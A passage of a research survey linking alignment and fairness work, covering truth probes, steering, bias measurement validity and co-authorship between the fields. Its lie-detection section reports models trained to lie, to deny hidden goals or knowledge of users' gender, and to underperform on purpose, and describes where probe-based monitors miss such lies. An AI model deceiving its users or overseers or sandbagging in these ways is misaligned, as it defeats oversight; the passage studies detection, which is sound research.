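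Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, consider this mostly an empirical question and adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding. The activations must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to be wrong. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reports that a single number, inferred from a capable model's answers and interpreted as its degree of belief, helps predict its answers to new prompts. This makes "belief" a useful word for describing what models do, but it doesn't show that any particular probe detects beliefs.

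### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a method that works without human labels. Contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true. It has three steps:

1. Turn each question into two texts with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe cannot simply read the last word.
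3. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, choosing the probe with the lowest loss.

The loss for one question is:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second part is needed because a probe could satisfy the first by assigning 0.5 to everything.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First part | Second part | Loss |
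|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss cannot show which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, in an attempt to mislead the models, had little effect on most of them, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's answers got worse while the information inside it stayed readable, which was the result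 alignment researchers had hoped for.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reduce the loss to zero by detecting any yes-or-no feature of the questions, instead of truth. For example, suppose a probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse to every other question. Both parts of the loss are then zero, whatever the right answers are.

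The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. Every unlabelled method they tried fell to 50% accuracy at classifying whether the reviews were positive, and many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word every time. They then replaced the random word with the opinion of an invented expert, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

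The probes may have found Alice's beliefs or, as Farquhar and colleagues note, they may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. A subtler version of the experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Its prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies, but didn't state her answer. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer she would have given, though other methods that use no labels mostly gave the correct one.

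The broader objection is that a model predicting internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a test of consistency cannot pick out the model's own beliefs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a further normalisation step meant to keep the probe from picking up other prominent features instead of knowledge. That could help with "Banana" and "Shed", but researchers still would not know whose beliefs a consistent direction represents.

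### Learning from labelled facts

Labels avoid some of these problems, but the early probes trained on labelled statements often misclassified negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell and trained it on statements about animals, cities and other subjects. It classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the scientific negations to only 53% to 60%.

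A score below 50% means the probe was detecting something that correlates negatively with truth in negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggest it could be how closely two things are associated. In the invented example below, the first number in each activation represents truth, and the second, which is three times as large, represents the association between the city and the country.

| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on the first two rows | Score, trained on all four rows |
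|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |

The difference between the averages is (2, 6) for the first two rows, and a probe using it misclassifies both negated statements. Including the negated statements cancels the association, so the difference becomes (2, 0) and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

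Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about city locations, Spanish translations and the sizes of numbers. Training on statements together with their opposites generally improved the probes. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified more than 95% of the translation statements correctly. Number comparisons and translations have little in common, so this is good evidence of a shared representation of truth for simple facts.

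They also tested whether the model used the direction. They added it to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true:

effect = (gap after adding − gap for false statements) ÷ (gap for true statements − gap for false statements)

The effect of adding a direction is calculated from the gap between two probabilities, that of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If the gap is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the gap for false statements to 0.56, it has risen by 1.36 out of a possible 1.6, an effect of 0.85. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction trained on city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85. Logistic regression on the same data classified the statements about as well, but its direction had an effect of only 0.33.

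A direction that separated likely from unlikely endings in ordinary text, with no true or false labels, had an effect of 0.70, which weakens this result. This may be because the true translation statements were also much more likely as text than the false ones. Negated statements give better evidence that truth probes detect more than likelihood, because a false sentence such as "Paris is not in France" is often likelier than its true counterpart. On data of that kind, probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance, while the truth probes did well.

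Later work mostly supports the reply to the negation objection. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts truth little better than chance on most of the standard datasets, so the probes must be detecting more than surface form. But the results depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts classified them almost perfectly from layer 4, yet up to layer 10 it systematically got the negated versions backwards. Testing only ordinary sentences would not have revealed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

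Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used truth directions to change a model's answers. They worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions chosen because some people answer them wrongly. They trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time, and by their measure the model's own answers were about 40 points less accurate than the probe. They then shifted the 48 most accurate heads while the model wrote:

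shift = strength × usual variation along the direction × direction

Steering raised the chat model Alpaca's main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment". Stronger steering produced more of those replies. With a small amount of data and the base model LLaMA-7B, putting example answers in the prompt scored higher than steering (49.5% versus 43.5%), and using both scored 51.4%.

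### Catching lies

A monitor has to catch a model's own lies, which is harder than classifying sentences about cities as true or false. A feature that responds to false statements would be the simplest internal sign of lying, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that it might also respond to false statements the model did not produce. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject known facts. It adds that several "deception" probes had in effect been trained only to detect lies.

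Researchers also need test models that actually lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is blue. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and in most they found little evidence of the belief the model was supposed to be hiding. So they trained 13 new models whose written reasoning showed a belief that their answers contradicted.

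On 31 ordinary models induced to lie by their prompts, detection improved with the model's ability. Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. The typical score for detectors that did not read the chain of thought fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. A language model that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about whether a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

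The new "Gender Secret" models would interest a fairness researcher. They use the user's gender when it seems relevant but deny knowing it when asked, and a company auditing a chatbot for discrimination could encounter the same behavior. One of the probes detected these denials when the researchers had prompted the models to make them, but not when they had trained the models to do so.

Newer probes have done better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) measures them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Its probes were trained on a different kind of falsehood, but scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on denials by five of eight models with hidden goals. They scored only 0.63 on a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The measures and test models differ from those of Cooney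 and colleagues, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set so that 2% of harmless turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, which would still produce about 100 false alarms per 10,000 harmless turns, it caught 18.9%. The probe also read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts written by another, Gemini. The probe could therefore detect that a transcript looked deceptive, but it could not show what Gemini had represented as true.

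How well a truth probe works depends heavily on the kinds of lies in its training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five. Probes trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28, so they usually ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on every kind together worked well on all of them. This is evidence for a general truth direction, but researchers can only include the kinds of lies they have thought of.

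*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies another way to train the wrong probe. If a model always does as it is told in the training examples, the true answer and the prescribed answer are perfectly correlated, and a probe can learn either. If it learns the prescribed answer, it fails when that correlation breaks, even though the truth is still readable from the activations. Testing on more examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, so researchers need examples that break the correlation.

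### Who decided what was true?

Truth probes may also detect common opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann write that a probe trained on labelled statements is "learning to predict the label, not the actual truth-value". The labels match the truth-values only if every label is right, so researchers choose statements that hardly anyone disputes. Marks and Tegmark used cities in widely recognised countries, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous translations by hand. From a collection of more general claims, they dropped every statement on which the human labellers had disagreed.

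These were sensible choices for finding out whether a truth direction exists, but they leave disputed claims untested. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe that detected what is "widely believed", or what educated people believe, would have done just as well on the same data. Levinstein and Herrmann list other possibilities, including "socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by most Westerners". They also give examples of claims that nobody could label without controversy, such as the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment.

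Even which country a city is in can be disputed. One of Marks and Tegmark's examples of a true statement is that Sevastopol is in Ukraine. Most governments agree, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it. One such statement would hardly change an average over a large dataset, but it shows that someone had to decide whose recognition counts, even in data chosen to be uncontroversial.

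TruthfulQA can separate truth from popular belief because many of its false answers are popular misconceptions. But each of its reference answers relies on a trusted online source, so a probe could still be detecting what such sources usually say. According to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), only about 2% of TruthfulQA's content is political, and the figure is under 1% for the other truth datasets examined.

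Researchers still use plain facts to find truth directions. *Social Priors* (2026) derived its direction from city locations, Spanish translations and their negations, then applied it to claims on other subjects. On 200 new true or false statements, the direction had an AUROC of at least 0.94 in all 15 models, but in the typical model it identified only half of the true statements at a threshold that let through 1% of false ones. This test is useful for statements with known answers, but it cannot show how the direction treats claims on which communities disagree.

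Some evidence suggests that models separate truth from opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used false statements that people in past eras had believed. The direction that separated these statements from claims those people would have rejected was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model did not treat "people believed this" as equivalent to "this is true". But modern text explicitly corrects most historical errors, so a misconception that most of the training text still repeats would be a harder test.

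Most probes also place every statement somewhere between true and false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a category for statements that are neither, and fills it with fiction and invented claims. A contested claim about immigration or policing doesn't fit that category either. It may be partly factual and partly a matter of values, or nobody may have established yet whether it is true.

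### Languages, dialects and disputed social claims

Language is the best-studied of the fairness questions, and the results are fairly encouraging. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that a single boundary could separate true from false statements across several languages. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) studied Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type every day. Probes trained only on Hindi or only on English detected wrong answers to Hinglish questions with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99. The Hindi-trained probes did better for all three models, so a developer who trained a probe only on English would give Hinglish speakers a somewhat worse detector.

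The labels make these numbers less certain. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. By this measure, Mistral was right 60.9% of the time in English but less than 1% of the time in Hindi and Hinglish, so its AUROCs for those two languages depend on very few correct answers. Singh made the Hinglish text by replacing words in Hindi sentences with English words from a dictionary, so it may not resemble the Hinglish people write.

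Translating a labelled dataset avoids the need for new labels but keeps the original choice of facts. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translated English questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic and kept the English labels. This tests whether a probe works in Amharic, but not whether it works on things that Amharic speakers know and English sources leave out. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which tested models' answers rather than probes, suggests that the choice of facts matters. It found smaller differences between five languages than expected, but models seemed to do better on universal subjects than on questions that depend on place or time.

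No published study seems to have tested truth probes on dialects. The closest evidence concerns other classifiers, such as the toxicity detectors that Blodgett and colleagues criticised for their treatment of African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which reward models, which score answers during training, also tended to give higher scores to other varieties. Truth probes may not share these faults, since they detect a different property. Negation would be a good first test, because African American English can use two negative words to express one negation, as in "He didn't see nobody", and probes have already failed on a single "not".

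The closest result on disputed social claims comes from *Telling FIBS*, whose probes detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But a judge had to decide which statements were false, so the test covers political claims with a checkable answer. It doesn't show what a probe does when the answer is in dispute.

The published criticism of truth probes is mostly about reliability. Levinstein and Herrmann mention Westerners, and Farquhar and colleagues mention cultures and political groups, because a probe that tracks what these groups believe would be a bad lie detector, but they do not ask who would be harmed. Fairness researchers have asked that about other systems, using the idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) gives the example of trusting a speaker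 less because of prejudice about who they are, and cites an argument that calling some data "knowledge" can hide harm to marginalised groups. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) says that fairness research rarely treats such injustice as a fairness problem.

It is reasonable to extend that argument to truth probes, though it was not made about them. Suppose a company used a probe to filter false claims out of search results, and the training labels came from reference works that omit what a community knows about its own history. The probe might then mark that community's accurate accounts as false. Steering a model towards "truth" could have a similar effect on its answers. Nobody has shown that either happens, and a probe trained on city locations might classify such accounts correctly.

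Researchers could begin to test whose answers a truth probe matches by using the statements that Marks and Tegmark dropped, because the original dataset records which ones the labellers disagreed on. They could train a probe on plain facts and apply it to those statements, but they would also need to collect labels from people with different backgrounds and languages. If evidence can settle a statement, they could check whether the probe's score matches the evidence or the majority's answer. When the disagreement is about values, no label would be correct, and a confident score in either direction would be a reason not to use the probe on such claims.

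## What counts as evidence that harm has been reduced?

Every experiment on a direction in a model's activations needs a way to tell whether the change reduced harm. Alignment researchers tend to accept causal evidence that changing an activation shifts the output as predicted, while an arbitrary change has much less effect. Fairness researchers tend to ask whether the measure captures the harm and whether anyone is better off.

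Zou and colleagues found a direction that separates famous quotations from invented ones, and subtracted it while a Llama-2 model completed famous quotations. The share it completed word for word fell from 89.3% to 47.6%, compared with 85.4% when they steered with a random direction. This is good causal evidence that the direction affects memorised text. Anyone can check whether a quotation matches, which is much easier than checking whether a model is less biased.

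### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes its vocabulary for this problem from the social sciences. A construct is something researchers cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, so they have to infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the resulting numbers are as measures of the construct.

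Fairness researchers' clearest example is a kind of model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. It treats the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. But Black and White patients with similar needs had very different past costs because they had unequal access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could still have selected the wrong patients.

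Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. The last column of the table applies each one to a score for how far a word leans towards "female".

| Aspect | Question | For the gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | "Nurse" leans female, as most people would expect |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct? | It has no place for people who are neither women nor men |
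| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures? | It correlates moderately with crowd workers' ratings |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | It might reflect how common a word is |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things? | It should predict unfair behaviour in applications |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | Jobs that employ few women should lean male |
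| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers may stop looking for bias once it reaches zero |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on some aspects of it and badly on others. Jacobs and Wallach add that people disagree about what fairness is, and that many disputes about formulas are really about values.

The three scores that Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, used for stories about people in various jobs illustrate this. For each job, they subtracted the share of stories about women from the share about men. "Neutrality" averages the size of these differences, and "skew" averages the differences with their signs. "Stereotype" instead subtracts the share of stories that go against the job's usual gender from the share that match it. Suppose three models write only about nurses and pilots:

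| Stories | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every nurse a woman, every pilot a man | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half women and half men in each job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model has a perfect skew score because its two stereotypes cancel out, while the second has a perfect stereotype score because it never writes about women. A developer who reports only one of these scores is therefore making a judgment about which problem matters.

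### What gender pairs and names leave out

A direction built from pairs like "she" and "he" can describe a person only as more female or more male. Its midpoint represents a lack of information about gender, which doesn't fit a non-binary person, whose gender may be known. Tests of what models write have the same gap. Lum and colleagues counted male and female pronouns in each story, classified the story by the majority, and dropped stories that had neither, which would have excluded a story that used only "they" for its main character. A model that always referred to non-binary people as "he" or "she" could therefore score as well as one that never did. Lum and colleagues acknowledge the limits of binary gender and say they kept it for consistency with earlier work.

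Names are an imperfect stand-in for race because they also carry other information. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), the problem was how often names appear. The researchers adapted an embedding to tweets from each of 214 American metropolitan areas and ran the association test of Caliskan and colleagues on each version. Where the test showed more bias against Black names, residents also showed more implicit bias on a psychological test (a correlation of 0.23), as one would expect if the embedding test were valid. But those areas also had less racial resentment and less residential segregation, the opposite of what one would expect.

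Word frequency explained the puzzle. Embeddings tend to put rare words near negative ones, and in regions where fewer Black people live, Black names are rarer on Twitter. Once the researchers accounted for the frequency of Black names, the association with implicit bias fell to 0.06, which chance could easily explain. None of the other associations remained statistically significant. The study shows that researchers should match names for frequency. But because it compared regions, it does not show that rarity alone produced the 2017 result, which came from comparing two groups of names within one embedding.

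Class can also interfere with measurements of bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) built a Spanish test of bias against migrants using names from research on which names people consider upper or lower class, because class and migration are closely related. A high score on such a test could reflect prejudice against poor people, migrants or both. They also dropped names such as "Amy" from an earlier translated test, because in Spanish-speaking communities these names are uncommon and sound upper class.

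Even a name that everyone associates with one race captures only part of what race means. Race is a social category, and much of its effect on people's lives comes from how others have treated them. Two résumés that differ only in the name, as in the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, can show whether a model reacts to the name. But this comparison holds education and work history constant, and discrimination may already have affected both. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about socioeconomic status. In the United States, a measure of it that didn't correlate with race would be suspect, because structural racism has linked the two. Removing everything that correlates with race from a vector could therefore also remove accurate information about people's circumstances.

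The right label for race depends on the question. A hiring audit needs the race an employer would infer from an application, while a study of patients' experiences may need the race the patients identify with.

### Bias in the vectors and bias in use

Researchers who correct embeddings usually hope to make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had confirmed this link, so they tested it in four steps:

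1. Train an embedding and measure its bias with the association test.
2. Build an application on it and measure how much better the application works for one group than for another.
3. Change the embedding to make it less biased or more biased, and measure both again.
4. Check whether the two measures rise and fall together.

The study covered English and Spanish, two kinds of embedding and two tasks. The tasks were detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." The study changed the embeddings themselves, so it was a causal test, which makes its mostly negative result more convincing.

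No relationship between embedding bias and application bias held in every condition. On the pronoun task, the two had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but not for fastText, which builds its vectors partly from pieces of words. For English hate speech, one measure of application bias rose with embedding bias when the researchers edited finished vectors, but fell when they rebalanced the training text. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation for gender in any condition. The researchers concluded that developers should test applications directly, although the association test is still useful for studying prejudice in human writing.

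One objection is that the two measures did not measure the same bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a new analysis in which the words for the association test came from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even an embedding with an association score of zero left an accuracy gap of about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the pronoun task. Matching the data for the two measures too closely can also mislead. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between internal and applied bias disappeared when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset.

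*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports strong agreement between bias in applied tasks and a measure based on directions inside newer models. But the individual correlations range from −0.94 to 1.00, both for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The applied measures disagreed with each other, so no internal measure could have matched them all. The correlations also cover only six topics in reviews, such as food and service, so they provide little evidence about bias involving social groups.

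Results for language models are mixed too. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for a model's original bias and its behaviour on prompted tasks, and found that bias can carry over. Lum and colleagues compared three short, artificial tests with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the average of three expected from picking a size at random. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so low bias in bedtime stories is weak evidence of low bias in language exercises.

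The most direct evidence comes from changing a model and then testing it in use. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then fine-tuned the models to make predictions from standard datasets on employment, income and credit. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last three rows give the difference between women and men in the rate of positive predictions.

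| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between stereotyped and opposite answers | 0.560 | 0.059 |
| Employment predictions | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Income predictions | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Credit predictions | 0.050 | 0.118 |

Almost all of the internal gap disappeared, but two of the applied gaps barely changed and the third more than doubled. Across three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved, and the improvement was statistically significant overall. Correcting internal bias therefore seems to help on average, but usually by much less than one would expect from the internal score. Asking Llama to revise its answers left an internal gap of 0.414, yet the gap in credit predictions fell to 0.003.

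A single score can make a training method look successful when it has only reversed the model's bias. One older method lowered the probability of stereotyped answers in Gemma-2 from 0.807 to 0 but raised the probability of the opposite answers to 1.

A model can also have a strong association that barely affects its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight recent models Chilean surnames and asked them to divide 100 points among schools and universities of different status. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status institutions 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models also scored invented people for jobs, research fellowships, university places and legal aid. In five of the eight models, including Gemini, changing a common surname to an elite one had almost no effect on the score. Across all eight, the correlation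 between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on scores was 0.20, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

Removing the association from these models would probably have made little difference to such decisions. But the profiles contained clear evidence about each person, and Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details can bring out a bias that simpler prompts miss. The study also found that Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores whenever a profile showed a surname, by about 3 to 6 points depending on the type of name. Comparing two names would not reveal this effect.

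### What share of sarcoidosis patients should be Black women?

Zou and colleagues asked models to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. They then steered Llama-2-Chat with the bias direction they had found using StereoSet's statements about race.

| Model | Women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 93% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 97% | 60% |
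| Llama-2-Chat 13B, steered | 55% | 13% |

By the causal standard, this is a substantial effect. As steering grew stronger, the share of Black women fell and then levelled off, and the share of women settled at 50%. The change was not only in gender, since about 62% of the women in the original descriptions were Black, and a fall in the number of women alone would have left Black women at about 34% of patients.

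The numbers do not show whether 13% is better than 60%. Zou and colleagues cite a study of real patients as evidence that GPT-4's descriptions were unrealistic, but they do not set a target. Disease statistics could supply one with this formula:

share of patients = (group's share of population × group's rate) ÷ rate in the whole population

Suppose 3 in 10,000 Black women have the disease, compared with 1 in 10,000 other people. These rates are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones.

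| Black women as a share of the population | Black women as a share of patients |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 33% | 60% |

With these rates, the steered model would be about right for a place where 5% of people are Black women, and the original model for a place where a third are. Better statistics would improve the rates but would not show which place the user had in mind. Official figures also count only people whom doctors have diagnosed, so if a group has less access to doctors, its true share of patients may be higher than the recorded one.

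The right share also depends on why someone wants the description. A hospital that uses invented records to plan its services would want them to match its own patients. A teacher writing ten cases might include more of the less typical patients, so that students learn to recognise the disease in anyone. If a user has given no reason to mention race, the best description might leave it out.

A diagnostic tool needs a different number, the chance that a particular person has sarcoidosis. In the last row of the table, 60% of sarcoidosis patients are Black women, but only 3 in 10,000 Black women have the disease. A tool that used the first figure in place of the second would flag sarcoidosis far too often in Black women, and might miss it in others. We can't tell from the descriptions whether either Llama model would make this mistake.

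The even split between women and men also needs checking. It might be close to the true ratio, but a model would also produce it if steering had made it ignore the disease and assign gender at random. Researchers could test this by steering the model while it describes patients with prostate cancer. If half of those patients were women, the method would have removed medical knowledge along with the stereotype.

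### Side effects of steering

By 2025, researchers had been trying to reduce social bias through steering for some years, and Anthropic had published a study of its own in 2024. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what else changes. They applied five steering methods to three small open models and tested them on 17 datasets, covering subjects such as bias, made-up facts, flattery, reasoning and political views. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, uses every test that the steering was not meant to affect:

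entanglement = square root of the average squared change

If three other scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, the average change is 0, but the entanglement is √(72 ÷ 3), or about 4.9. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts an improvement as much as a loss, so entanglement measures how much a model changed, not whether it got worse. For political views, no direction of change is obviously better, and Siu and colleagues call their choice to report the share of left-leaning answers arbitrary.

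The next table shows the reduction in bias per unit of entanglement. Entanglement cannot be negative, so a negative number means that bias got worse.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method from *Representation Engineering* | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |
| Erasing a mean-difference direction | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| Adding a mean-difference direction | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |

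The method from *Representation Engineering* did best on Gemma and Qwen and worst on Llama, so a developer cannot assume that a result from one model will hold for another. A method can also have a high ratio even if its benefit is small. No successful method improved bias by as much as 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on these tests.

The side effects were hard to predict. Steering against bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen gave made-up answers. In one setting, reducing Qwen's implicit bias appeared to increase its explicit bias. Steering against made-up answers shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Reasoning hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed most of these effects.

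Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to affect. This reduced side effects in most cases but worked poorly for bias. They suggest that questions about bias look too much like ordinary ones, so the steering switched on too often. This is a particular problem for fairness, because even an ordinary request, such as one for a bedtime story, can lead to a biased answer.

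The benchmark measures bias by asking a model multiple-choice questions and whether it agrees with toxic statements. Lum and colleagues found that results on artificial tests like these predicted little about bias in realistic writing tasks. A steering method could therefore have a good ratio on this benchmark without reducing harm to job applicants or patients.

### What each standard catches

Fairness researchers need causal tests to avoid crediting a method with an effect that has another cause. In Nguyen and Tan's work on hiring, for example, removing random directions lowered the bias score almost as much as averaging out race. The small gains in employment and income predictions that Arzaghi and colleagues found might also have another cause. Their method changes the model's parameters, so comparing it with an equally large but unrelated change would help show whether balancing the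 gendered answers caused the improvement.

By asking about validity, researchers can detect a method that reliably does the wrong thing. The training that reversed Gemma's prejudice had a large, targeted effect, and researchers could recognise it as a failure only by asking what a fair answer would be. Alignment researchers face the same risk when they steer a model towards "honesty" and judge the result by labels that may be wrong.

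A study of sarcoidosis could meet both standards. Researchers would first choose a purpose, such as teaching medical students in a particular city. They would ask doctors and patients, including Black women with the disease, what a good set of cases should contain. They would compare the steering method with steering in a random direction and with a prompt that states the desired mix of patients, and check whether steering made descriptions of other diseases worse. Finally, they would train students on each set of cases and test how well they diagnose patients from different groups. If students who learned from the steered cases missed the disease more often in Black women, the method would have done harm even if it changed the percentages as intended.

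## How much the two communities use each other's work

Three teams have counted links between fairness and alignment research in published papers, and all three found the fields largely separate. But each team defined the fields differently and counted a different kind of link, and none counted how often one field uses the other's methods.

### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those containing a word from their lists of safety and ethics terms, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers, in which 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors.

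Their separate figures are lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. This looks like a mistake, but the numbers agree if a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total and once against each side. Out of 100 collaborations, about 47 would then be within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between them:

safety = 47 ÷ (47 + 17) = 73%

ethics = 36 ÷ (36 + 17) = 68%

total = (47 + 36) ÷ 100 = 83%

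This arithmetic leaves out the "mixed" authors, who make up 51% of the people in the network, so the 83.1% seems to describe only authors whose papers all fall on one side. If those authors had paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within one field.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on a few people, because 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network. They could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five co-author links, which is fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance but more than the 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are evidently not closely connected to each other either.

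### What papers say about the other field

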